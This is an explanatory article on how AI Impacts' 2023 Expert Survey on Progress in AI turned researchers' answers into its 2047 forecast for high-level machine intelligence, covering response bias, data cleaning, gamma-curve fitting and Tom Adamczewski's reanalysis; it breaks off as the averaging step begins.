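# How the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI turned its respondents' answers into a forecast of 2047

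## What the survey asked and what the 2047 figure says

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends the Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who publish in leading AI research venues. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology, and the questions have stayed almost the same. The best-known result, from October 2023, is a forecast of a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

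AI Impacts computed the 2047 date from 1,714 sets of three numbers and did not ask anyone about that year. Combining the same numbers in another way can give a different date.

### Who answered

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. These were the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

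AI Impacts sent invitations from 11 October and closed the survey on the 24th. It first invited two pilot groups of about a thousand people each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered money gave substantially more answers, and AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. The invitation letter described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people would have little chance to opt in or out because of their opinions.

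85% of the recipients did not respond, which could bias the results if they differed from those who did. Grace and her co-authors looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. Most such traits had no statistically significant link to answers about HLMI, but region did. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the combined date is probably slightly too late. Of the 1,609 respondents whose region the authors plot, 624 had studied in Asia, and by rough arithmetic, scaling that group up to its full share would make the combined date less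 than a year earlier.

The choice of venues made even less difference. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences with those from the new venues, and the two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months.

The respondents all know AI research, but they are not necessarily skilled at forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

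The 2047 figure is based on 1,714 answers, although 2,778 people took the survey. Most of the difference arose because AI Impacts kept the questionnaire short by putting most questions to a random fraction of respondents, and roughly a third never saw the HLMI question. Those who did see it were chosen at random, so they should still resemble the whole group. Critics have sometimes read gaps like this as a sign that respondents skipped questions, but skipping accounts for only a minority of the missing answers here.

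### What the question covers

The HLMI question defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They were also to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

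A machine that can do nearly every task does not meet this standard, and neither does one that can do every task but costs more than a human worker. The standard doesn't require anyone to be using the machines, though, so most people might still have their jobs in 2047 even if HLMI became feasible that year.

The assumption about science makes 2047 a conditional forecast. Respondents had to set aside futures in which, say, a large war stops research for a decade, however likely they thought those were. An unconditional forecast from the same people would presumably be somewhat later. The question doesn't define "disruption", so each respondent had to decide whether, for example, a long government ban on AI research would count.

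AI Impacts asked other respondents a similar question about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts did not use the FAOL answers to calculate the 2047 figure.

### Two ways of asking for a date

People can answer the same question differently depending on how it is framed, so AI Impacts asked about timing in two ways.

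In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent sees probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and writes a number of years next to each. In the questionnaire for the previous, nearly identical round, AI Impacts (2022) labelled these a small chance, an even chance and a high chance. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent sees spans of 10, 20 and 40 years and writes a probability next to each. For someone answering in October 2023, those spans end in 2033, 2043 and 2063.

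The survey software assigned respondents to the two framings at random in a ratio of 1:1, and each person kept the same framing through the whole survey, to limit confusion. When Grace and her co-authors plot the HLMI answers by framing, they count 875 people with fixed probabilities and 837 with fixed years. (The two groups add up to 1,712, two fewer than the total in the main text.)

In the fixed-years framing, the longest span is 40 years for the HLMI question and 50 years for the other milestones. Grace and her co-authors explain in a footnote that the 40 got into the HLMI question by mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. The mistake has a limited effect on the 2047 figure, since 2047 falls between two years, 2043 and 2063, that the fixed-years respondents did judge. It matters more for the far end of the forecast, because about half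 of the respondents gave no information on any year after 2063, and the shape of their curves beyond that point comes from the fitting procedure.

### Reading a probability curve

Both framings yield three pairs of a year and a probability. Each probability is the chance that the event will have happened by that year. It cannot be lower for a later year, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

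Let *T* be the number of years from 2023 until HLMI becomes feasible. The function

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

then gives, for every number of years *t*, the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. The plainer name for its graph is a cumulative curve.

A respondent with the fixed-probabilities form might write 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. On a chart of probability against year, her answers are points at 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. Her cumulative curve starts at zero in 2023 and passes through these points, rising steeply at first and then more slowly as it nears 100%. The height of the curve gives her probability by any year, including those she never mentioned. The curve also gives the year when she reaches any chosen probability.

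Her curve reaches 50% in 2043. This is her 50% year, the median of her probability distribution, so she thinks HLMI is as likely to come after 2043 as before it. She has not predicted that it will come in 2043 itself, and she may well consider any single year unlikely.

Suppose she had been given the fixed-years form instead. With the same expectations, she would have written something like 25% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years and 80% for 40 years. Two of the dots would move, but they would stay on the same curve. A perfectly consistent person would therefore produce the same curve on either form, but in practice the fixed-years group's answers implied much later dates.

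The published 2047 is the year in which a single curve, made by AI Impacts by averaging all the respondents' curves, reaches 50%. "Median" can also refer to the median respondent's date, which is the middle date when the respondents' own 50% years are put in order. The two dates can differ, so a newspaper sentence such as "half of AI researchers expect this by 2047" does not follow from the result.

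### From the answers to the date

AI Impacts' web page for the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), describes the calculation in one sentence, as fitting a gamma curve to each response and then averaging the curves. The full process, including the work before and after this calculation, has four steps.

1. **Clean.** AI Impacts removes unusable answers, such as probabilities that fall as time passes, and repairs those whose meaning is plain.
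2. **Fit.** For each remaining respondent, a program looks for the curve that comes closest to the three dots, choosing from the gamma distributions, a family of curves on positive numbers that two parameters determine completely.
3. **Average.** For every year, the program takes the ordinary mean of all the respondents' probabilities, and these means together form one new cumulative curve, the mean curve.
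4. **Read off.** The dates in the headline are the years in which the mean curve reaches the probabilities of interest.

The mean curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which is 24 years after the survey (*n* = 1,714).

Each of the four steps could have been done differently. Someone has to decide which answers are unusable, why to use gamma curves, what "closest" means, and why to combine differing views by taking the mean. Pooling the answers from both framings is also a choice.

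### The paper and the reanalysis

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* exists in two versions. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) came out in January 2024, three months after the survey. The peer-reviewed version, which is the one to cite, appeared in October 2025 as article 9 in volume 84 of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR). Both give the same dates for HLMI, 2027 and 2047, but the JAIR version is more consistent in places. For instance, the preprint first states that all but four of 39 narrower tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, then lists six exceptions. The JAIR version gives the number as six throughout.

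The authors registered the survey and their analysis plan in advance and put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can redo the calculation. The main independent test of the method is by Tom Adamczewski, who develops software for constructing probability distributions. AI Impacts (2024) published his report in December of that year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers, varying the family of curves, the measure of misfit, the rule for combining respondents' forecasts, and the questions pooled.

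Adamczewski's analysis is mostly independent. He did not co-write the paper, and he wrote his code from scratch because the earlier analysis depended on notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in a specific, undocumented order. But AI Impacts published his work, recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and plans to use his code for future rounds. Still, his criticisms are specific, and other people can check them because the code is open.

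Adamczewski's comparison table gives 2047 as the 50% year under the original settings, which matches the paper. On the same curve, the probability reaches 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The forecast is very lopsided. The mean curve takes eight years to reach 20%, another 16 to reach 50%, and 63 more to reach 80%. The 2047 date alone doesn't show that a fifth of the combined probability lies beyond 2110. He recommends that people who report the survey avoid reducing it to one year if at all possible, and give two points on the curve instead.

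## Cleaning the answers before any curve is fitted

Respondents typed their forecasts into text boxes, and some answers were impossible, incomplete or not a number. Grace and colleagues list their rules for handling such answers in an appendix. They applied the rules to every milestone for which respondents were asked to give three pairs of a year and a probability: HLMI, FAOL, the individual occupations and the 39 narrower tasks. That came to 17,793 questions from 2,752 respondents. Only about a tenth of those questions were about HLMI.

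| Reason for dropping the answer | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 555 | 206 |
| Probabilities add up to 100, and the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 117 | 67 |
| No numeric probability | 21 | not given |
| No numeric year | 95 | not given |
| Incomplete | 568 | 185 |

If no answer is counted in two rows of the list, the team dropped 1,356 answers, or 7.6%. The list doesn't break these down by milestone, so a count for HLMI alone would have to come from the anonymised answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. If HLMI answers were faulty about as often as the rest, the team dropped roughly 140 of them and kept the 1,714 used for the published forecast. That is not a large share. AI Impacts points out that a similarly large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), apparently excluded 20% of its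 completed questionnaires.

On a rough estimate, including the 140 missing answers would move the 2047 date by about four years at most. Going by its 20%, 50% and 80% dates, the mean curve is probably rising by about one percentage point a year around 2047. If all 140 people had been certain that HLMI would come by 2047, including them would lift the curve by just under four points and make the date about four years earlier. If they had all been certain that it would not, the date would be about four years later. Neither is at all likely. If they had given 60% on average where everyone else gave 50%, the date would move by less than a year.

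### Probabilities that fall over time

A respondent with the fixed-years form might write 50% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 20% for 40 years, but a cumulative probability can't fall over time. On the fixed-probabilities form, the same error would be writing fewer years for 90% than for 10%.

The 206 people who made this error made it an average of 2.7 times each, though the average respondent had only six or seven milestone questions. Typing mistakes would not cluster like that, so many of these people probably misread the question.

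The three numbers in the example add up to 100, which suggests a likely misreading. The respondent may have divided 100% among three periods, with 50% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 20% for the twenty after that. The survey required cumulative probabilities, which in that case would have been 50%, 80% and 100%.

People who divide up 100% in this way sometimes give rising numbers, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, which look like a normal forecast. Grace and colleagues dropped such an answer only if the same person had given falling probabilities for another milestone, which they took as a sign of a continuing misunderstanding. Dropping every answer that adds up to 100 would also have removed sensible forecasts, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. A person who misread the form every time but always wrote rising numbers therefore stays in the data.

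If this misreading was common, the rules make the combined date slightly too late. Among people who divide up 100%, those whose numbers fall expect HLMI soon, and the rules drop them. Those whose numbers rise stay in, but the program misinterprets their answers. For example, someone who answered 20%, 30% and 50% meant an even chance by 2043, but the program treats this as an even chance by 2063.

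The effect is still small. At the average error rate, about 58 HLMI answers had falling probabilities. If all of them came from this misreading, restoring them with their intended meaning would make the date about a year earlier. If one in twenty of the remaining fixed-years respondents had also misread the form, correcting their answers would make it roughly another half a year earlier. But the team would have had to guess what people meant. A respondent who writes 90%, 70% and 40% may have been giving the chance that HLMI has *not* yet arrived, which would need a different correction.

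### Blanks, words and calendar years

Incomplete answers are the largest group in the table. The team could have kept some of them, because two points are enough to determine a gamma curve. Dropping them doesn't bias the forecast if people left boxes blank at random, but they may not have. Someone who can't name a year for a 90% chance may doubt that HLMI will ever be that likely, and leaving her out then makes the combined date a little too early. If the 59 or so people who left the HLMI answer incomplete would have given it a 40% chance by 2047 instead of 50%, including them would make the date about four months later.

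The team converted non-numeric answers to numbers where the meaning was clear, such as "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20, and dropped those it could not interpret. The 95 answers without a usable year may have come mostly from people who expect a long wait, since it is easier to name a number for something expected soon. At the average rate, only about ten of these answers concern HLMI. Even if all ten people thought HLMI had no chance by 2047, including them would delay the forecast date by no more than three or four months.

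Some respondents wrote a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years. The team treated any number above 2000 and below 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, so that "2033" became 10. (In one place the appendix has this rule applying to the fixed-years form, which must be a slip, because respondents wrote only probabilities on that form.)

This correction matters more per answer than any of the exclusions. Without it, a respondent who expects HLMI in 2033 would be recorded as expecting it in 2,033 years, so one of the more optimistic people in the survey would count as one of the most sceptical. Grace and colleagues don't report how many answers they changed. For every 1% of respondents who made this mistake, leaving it uncorrected would lower the mean curve at 2047 by about half a percentage point or more, which would delay the forecast date by about half a year or more.

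The rule could also make the opposite mistake, changing an answer to 477 years when the respondent really meant 2,500. But either forecast adds almost nothing to the probability by 2047, so the mistake would hardly matter.

### Counts that do not match

The appendix gives inconsistent numbers in a few places. The number of people who gave falling probabilities is 206 in the list of exclusions but 196 in a later passage on preparing the data. The number whose answers added up to 100 is 67 in the list and 7 in the later passage. The total of 1,714 HLMI answers also differs by two from the sum of the two framings.

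None of this changes the result much. Adding or removing two answers can shift the 50% year by about three weeks. The gap between 67 and 7 people corresponds to only about ten HLMI answers, which could move the date by a few months at most.

Grace and colleagues do not say in the appendix which of the cleaning rules were in their preregistered plan. Researchers who choose such rules after seeing the data can steer the result, but these rules remove so few answers that Grace and colleagues would have had very little to gain by doing so.

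### "Never" as 100,000,000 years

On the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent could write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Dropping these answers would have removed some of the most sceptical people from the survey. The team kept them and recorded each as 100,000,000 years. For the 2022 round, it had used the longest time any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues report that the results were insensitive to this choice of upper bound.

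It is easy to see why in the case of someone who writes "never" in all three boxes. Call the bound *B*. The fitted curve then reaches 50% only after about *B* years. In the simplest gamma curve, where the chance of arrival is the same in every year that HLMI has not yet arrived, the probability after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*B*)

For 2047, *t* is 24. With a bound of 100,000,000 years, the probability is about 0.00002%. With a bound of a million years it is 0.002%, and with a bound of only 10,000 years it is still below 0.2%. So this respondent contributes almost zero in any year on the chart, whichever bound the team picks. She still lowers the mean, as she should, because she adds almost nothing to the sum of the probabilities but counts as one more person when the program divides by the number of respondents.

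The averages in Adamczewski's reanalysis show that hardly anyone answered "never" about HLMI. The mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. With 875 people in the group, each "never" adds about 114,000 years to the mean, so four of them account for that figure almost exactly. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, far too low to include even one "never". It seems that four people answered "never" for 90% but gave ordinary numbers for 10% and 50%.

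Suppose one of the four answered 20 years, 100 years and "never". A gamma curve can pass through her first two answers, but it then rises to nearly 100% within a thousand years. That is well before any bound the team might have chosen, so the bound makes no difference to her curve either. The curve does not, however, reflect her doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive. In any case, four people in 1,714 could not have moved the 2047 date by more than a month or two.

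The fixed-years form had no box for "never". A respondent who thought HLMI was impossible would have put 0% for all three spans, and the team didn't need to recode that.

### The answers before fitting

Adamczewski also tabulates the answers about HLMI before any curve was fitted. They already include the team's code for "never", as the mean of 457,000 years shows. The table's 15th and 85th percentiles bound the middle 70% of answers to each question.

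| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The choice of cleaning rule shifts the forecast by a few months, which is small compared with the spread and imprecision of the replies. Respondents at the 15th percentile put the even chance at 2030, and those at the 85th put it at 2073. Most of the numbers are also round, so a reply of 20 years could easily mean anything from 15 to 25.

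The two forms already give different results before any curve is fitted. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years, or 2043. On the fixed-years form, the median chance at 20 years is only 30%, and it reaches 50% at 40 years, in 2063. The means for the fixed-years group are similar, at 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% after about 35 years, in 2058. The curve fitting therefore contributes little to this group's later dates, which come from the answers themselves.

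At least about 125 of the 837 respondents in that group gave HLMI a 0% chance within 10 years, since the 15th percentile of the answers is 0%. Taken literally, they considered HLMI by 2033 impossible, but some of them probably thought it was very unlikely and rounded down.

The cleaning rules keep these zeros, which barely affects an ordinary mean. If 125 people had written 1% instead of 0%, the combined probability for 2033 would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. Adamczewski notes that many respondents wrote exactly 0% or 100%, which is a much more serious problem for geometric pooling of odds.

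## Fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers

After cleaning the data, AI Impacts has probabilities for fixed years from about half of the respondents and years for fixed probabilities from the others. The two kinds of answer can't be averaged directly. Suppose one person gives a 30% chance by 2043, and another gives 35 years for a 50% chance. Their answers don't include the second person's probability for 2043 or the year when the first person's probability reaches 50%. Fitting a full cumulative curve to each person's answers provides both numbers for both people.

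This is the main reason Adamczewski gives for fitting curves. He thinks it may be better to look at the raw answers when working within a single framing. To test whether forecasts had changed between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues directly compared the 50% answers from the fixed-probabilities form. The fixed-years form doesn't allow this, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next. It also doesn't allow a direct comparison of HLMI with FAOL at the longest span, because that span differs between the two questions.

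A fitted curve always contains more information than the respondent gave. Each respondent typed three numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve fitted to them, so could not object to it.

Fitting puts all the answers into one format, but it does nothing to remove the disagreement between the two groups.

### The gamma curve

The gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, both positive. Its cumulative curve is

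*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*

where *t* is the number of years since the survey. Γ(*k*) is the value of the same integral taken all the way to infinity, and dividing by it makes the curve rise from 0 to exactly 1.

The scale, *θ*, is a number of years, and doubling it moves every date on the curve twice as far from 2023. The shape, *k*, determines how the chance that HLMI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already, changes over time. With *k* = 1, this chance is the same every year. With *k* above 1, it starts near zero and grows, so the curve looks like a leaning S. With *k* below 1, it is highest at the start, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. The average wait is *k* times *θ*.

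The gamma distribution suits this question in some ways, because it gives no probability to dates before the survey and has a long right tail, as most people's forecasts of AI do. But its curve always approaches 100%, and once the curve is high, the remaining doubt shrinks by roughly the same factor every *θ* years. So it can't easily represent someone who thinks HLMI will probably come soon but could take centuries if it doesn't.

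For each respondent, a program searches for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

*L* = (*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are her three probabilities, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the corresponding years. The sum is the loss function, and statisticians call this method least squares. The program uses the same formula for both forms, so it measures the misfit in probability even on the fixed-probabilities form, where the survey chose the probabilities and the respondent chose the years.

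### Where the gamma came from

The survey first used the gamma distribution in its 2016 round. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in one sentence of their statistical appendix and give no reason for choosing this family of curves. Their chart of the combined forecast also shows a smooth regression line through all the respondents' points together, which requires no individual curves, but they took the published dates from the gamma curves. The paper on the 2023 survey repeats the procedure and also gives no reason for the choice.

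Adamczewski criticises imposing a family of distributions on the answers. He says that doing so can be right when there is a strong theoretical case for the family. For instance, if experts think of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, a normal distribution makes sense even where it conflicts with their stated numbers. He knows of no strong theoretical argument for any family here.

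When the gamma's shape *k* is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for *k* breakthroughs that must come one after another, each with a constant chance per year and taking *θ* years on average. This could describe AI research, which is a possible reason to use the gamma. But the survey papers do not give this reason, respondents were not asked to think in that way, and the program can fit a shape of 1.5, which is not a number of breakthroughs. A more practical reason for keeping the gamma after 2016 is that changing the method would have made the rounds harder to compare.

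David Atkinson later fitted a gamma curve to each of a set of individual forecasts of artificial general intelligence in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that AI Impacts' surveys had inspired the approach.

### A set of answers that fits well

For the respondent who wrote 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years comes close to all three answers. The respondent's answers are also the medians for the three questions.

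| | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | Loss *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Shape 1.5, scale 16.5 | 10.5% | 51.1% | 89.1% | 0.00022 |
| Shape 1.6, scale 15.5 | 9.4% | 50.3% | 89.5% | 0.00007 |

For a shape of 1.5 the integral has a closed form, so anyone can check the second row with a calculator that has the error function (erf):

*F*(*t*) = erf(√*u*) − (2/√π) √*u* e^(−*u*), with *u* = *t*/*θ*

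At 20 years, *u* is 20/16.5, or about 1.21. The two terms are 0.881 and 0.370, and their difference is 0.511. Her answer was 0.50, so this point adds 0.011², or about 0.00012, to the loss, the largest of the three contributions.

The gamma curve in the third row of the table fits her answers better still, and nearly as well as any gamma curve can. All three errors are below one percentage point, which is far smaller than the imprecision in an answer like "20 years".

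Her curve gives a probability of about 24% after 10 years and 82% after 40, so the program can average her curve with those of people who had the fixed-years form. It gives 59% after 24 years, which is her contribution to the combined probability for 2047.

### Three answers and two parameters

Her answers fit well by luck. The scale stretches all dates by the same factor, so the ratio between two dates depends only on the shape.

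| Shape *k* | Years to 50% ÷ years to 10% | Years to 90% ÷ years to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Her ratios are 4 and 2.5, almost the same as those in the row for a shape of 1.5. A curve that matched her first two answers exactly would have a shape of about 1.52 and would reach 90% after 52 or 53 years instead of 50.

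Suppose another respondent also writes 5 and 20 years, but 150 years for a 90% chance. His ratios are 4 and 7.5. A gamma distribution with an upper ratio of 7.5 has a shape below 0.5, which makes its lower ratio more than 28. Changing the scale doesn't change either ratio, so the program has to miss at least one of his answers.

The least-squares curve for him has a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years. It passes within a fraction of a percentage point of his first two answers, but at 150 years, where he answered 90%, it is above 99.9%. The curve reaches 90% after about 53 years, in 2076, almost a century before the 2173 date he gave.

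### Poor fits among the real answers

Adamczewski found many cases like this. He plotted nine of the original gamma fits from the fixed-probabilities form, chosen to represent the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. As the fits got worse, the curves increasingly matched two answers well and missed the third, although a curve with moderate errors on all three was possible. In two of the worst examples, the curve ran exactly through two points and missed the third badly. In every such case, the badly missed answer was the one for 10% or 90%. He saw similar failures in the fits to the fixed-years answers.

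Adamczewski measures the gap between a respondent's answer and the fitted curve in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which according to Adamczewski multiplies the odds by 777. The same factor would raise a 50% chance to above 99.8%. Exactly 99.98% would give a factor of only about 555, while a factor of 777 corresponds to 99.986%, so he seems to have cut the percentage off after two decimals.

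In another example, around the 84th percentile of the ranking, the curve's odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. The curve must have been too low there, at just under 1%, because an error of that size in the other direction would have put it at 59%, which a least-squares fit would be very unlikely to produce.

In what he calls an informal analysis, Adamczewski estimates from these plots that squared error leads to extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He chose the examples by ranking the fits by log loss, which is particularly sensitive to errors close to 0% and 100%. The estimate therefore describes how often the curves fail by that stricter standard, although they are the best available by squared error, the measure AI Impacts used to fit them.

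### Squared error and log loss

The program fits the outer answers poorly because *L* penalizes some errors there very little. A curve that is too high at the 90% point can't go above 100%, so the error is at most 0.1 and the penalty at most 0.01. The same limit applies to a curve that is too low at the 10% point. At the 50% point, the penalty can reach 0.25. Ignoring the respondent's doubts about the distant future therefore adds no more to *L* than missing the middle answer by ten percentage points, and when the three answers conflict, it often minimizes *L*.

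The way the program searches makes the problem worse. When it changes a parameter slightly, the penalty at one point changes by

2(*F* − *p*) × (the change in *F*)

The curve is almost flat near 100%, and small changes in the shape or scale parameter barely move it there. The program could correct the error only by changing the parameters a lot, which would spoil the fit at the other two points.

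Adamczewski argues that the right measure is log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

*L*_log = −Σ [*p* ln *F* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *F*)]

This sum runs over the same three points. It is smallest when *F* equals *p* everywhere, but it grows without limit if *F* approaches 100% while *p* stays at 90%, because ln(1 − *F*) then goes to minus infinity. For a small change in a parameter, the penalty at one point now changes by

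(*F* − *p*) / (*F*(1 − *F*)) × (the change in *F*)

Dividing by *F*(1 − *F*) makes up for the flatness of the curve. It multiplies the effect by 4 where the curve is at 50% and by about 7,000 where it is at 99.986%.

The respondent's answer of 90% became 99.986% on the fitted curve. Measured by squared error, that miss is as bad as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%, but measured by log loss it is as bad as fitting 91% to the same answer.

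Adamczewski argues for log loss by treating each answer as a forecast with two outcomes, "HLMI by then" and "no HLMI by then". The log loss for each answer then differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He admits this is only an intuitive argument, since the program fits one continuous curve to a few points.

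Log loss has a cost of its own. Here are both fits for the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 150 years:

| | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 150 years | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 2043 |
| Least squares | 10% | 50% | above 99.9% | 2043 |
| Log loss | 17% | 40% | 92% | 2053 |

The log-loss curve preserves his long tail, but it reaches a 50% chance ten years later than he did. It may still be the better choice if the aim is to describe what he believes about the next century and a half. But the published forecast is mainly about the year with a 50% chance, and the least-squares curve is arguably better for that. Adamczewski is right that squared error can badly distort a respondent's view, but that doesn't make log loss better for every use of the curves.

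### Weibull, generalised gamma and interpolated curves

Adamczewski also changed the family of curves. He tried several standard families, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma, and fitted each with both squared error and log loss.

The Weibull has two parameters, like the gamma, so it cannot match three arbitrary points either. The generalised gamma adds a third, the power to which it raises *t*/*θ* in the gamma formula. Adamczewski concluded from many trials that it still cannot match every set of three answers, but had found no proof and asked readers to send one.

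No generalised gamma with the usual positive parameters can pass through 10%, 50% and 90% answers of 5, 20 and 150 years. On a logarithmic scale, changing the curve's scale parameter only shifts it, and changing its power parameter only stretches it. Neither affects the ratio of the distance between the 50% and 90% points to the distance between the 10% and 50% points, so this ratio depends only on the shape parameter. It goes from about 0.37 to 1 as the shape goes from zero to infinity, but for these three answers it is ln(7.5)/ln(4), or about 1.45.

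Adamczewski's own solution is to use what he calls flexible distributions, which he builds by interpolation. They pass exactly through any number of points and are simple and smooth in between, and the user can set a lower or upper bound. He had developed them over several years for problems like this one, and says they are the only solution he knows of.

The full mathematics and algorithm behind MakeDistribution, his software, are proprietary. Anyone can try the curves in its free web interface, but his analysis code calls a paid version. To keep the work reproducible, he stored everything the service returned in the public repository, including the fitted curves for the 2023 survey. Other people can therefore average his curves again and check that they run through the answers, but they can't inspect the rule that draws them. To fit the answers from a new round, they would need the paid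 service or a different method.

An exact match is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because most answers are round numbers. A curve that misses an answer by one percentage point may describe the respondent's beliefs just as well as one that hits it. But rounding can't explain the worst gamma fits, such as a curve that reaches a 90% chance at 53 years when the respondent wrote 150.

Between the three answers and beyond them, an interpolated curve is still guesswork.

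### How little the combined curve changes

None of these alternatives changed the combined forecast much. Adamczewski saw "hardly any impact" from switching to log loss. The flexible curves made barely more difference, and the Weibull and the generalised gamma made little difference with either loss function. He ran many more variations, and none had a dramatic effect. He shows these comparisons as combined curves on a chart and doesn't give the change in years for each one. In his summary, he rates the numerical impact of the flexible curves as minimal but says he is highly confident that they are an improvement.

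The result surprised him somewhat, because the poor fits seemed to follow a pattern, and errors in a consistent direction should not cancel out. He suggests this happened because most of the fits were acceptable. He also looked at the errors at each point the respondents were asked about. Several of the distributions were clearly biased, but in most of them about 80% of the errors were quite close to zero. He says in a footnote that he still does not fully understand why the effect is so small and has not prioritized a more rigorous analysis.

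The way the mean is calculated suggests some further reasons, though these are inferences, not his findings. The combined probability for 2047 depends only on the value of each person's curve at 24 years. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years, so for many people 2047 is near the one answer that the gamma curve never misses badly. On the fixed-years form, 2047 falls between two years that everyone was asked about, only four years after the first. A curve close to both answers leaves little room for error between them. The answers for those two years can also be used to check the average without fitting a curve.

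The mean also depends on differences in probability, as squared error does. A change from 90% to 99.986% is huge in odds but only about ten percentage points. One such error among 1,714 people raises that year's mean by less than 0.006 points. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the mean would be 1.5 points too high.

Errors in different people's curves can also offset each other. For the man who answered 5, 20 and 150 years, the least-squares curve is at 58% after 24 years, in 2047, and the log-loss curve is at 44%, so log loss lowers his contribution by 14 points. Someone who answered three times as many years to each question (15, 60 and 450) gets a curve of the same shape, stretched threefold. Her least-squares curve is at 19% in 2047 and her log-loss curve is at 23%, so log loss raises her contribution by four points. For people with long tails, log loss raises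 the early part of the curve and lowers the later part, and how soon they expect HLMI determines which part 2047 falls in.

Suppose that 15% of all respondents were exactly like him, and that no opposite changes in other respondents' curves offset the changes in theirs. Fitting with log loss would then lower the mean curve at 2047 by about two points. Since the curve rises by roughly one point a year there, the 50% date would move from 2047 to about 2049. A smooth curve through all three of his answers would be in the mid-fifties after 24 years, only a few points below the gamma, and switching to such curves would delay the date by about half a year.

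Fitting errors could shift the later dates more. In 2110, when the mean curve reaches 80%, his gamma curve is at 98%, while a smooth curve through his answers would be nearer 83%. If 15% of respondents were like him, the mean would be about two points too high in 2110. The mean curve rises slowly by then, so correcting it could make the 80% date at least five years later. The comparisons with real answers suggest a smaller shift, but a later date is plausible because a gamma curve tends to understate the probability that respondents leave for the distant future.

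All of this depends on taking an ordinary average of the probabilities. Averaging odds instead would give a lot of weight to the difference between 90% and 99.986%, so the choice of curve could matter much more.

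## Averaging the curves and reading off the dates

Once every respondent has a curve, the program averages them with a simple formula:

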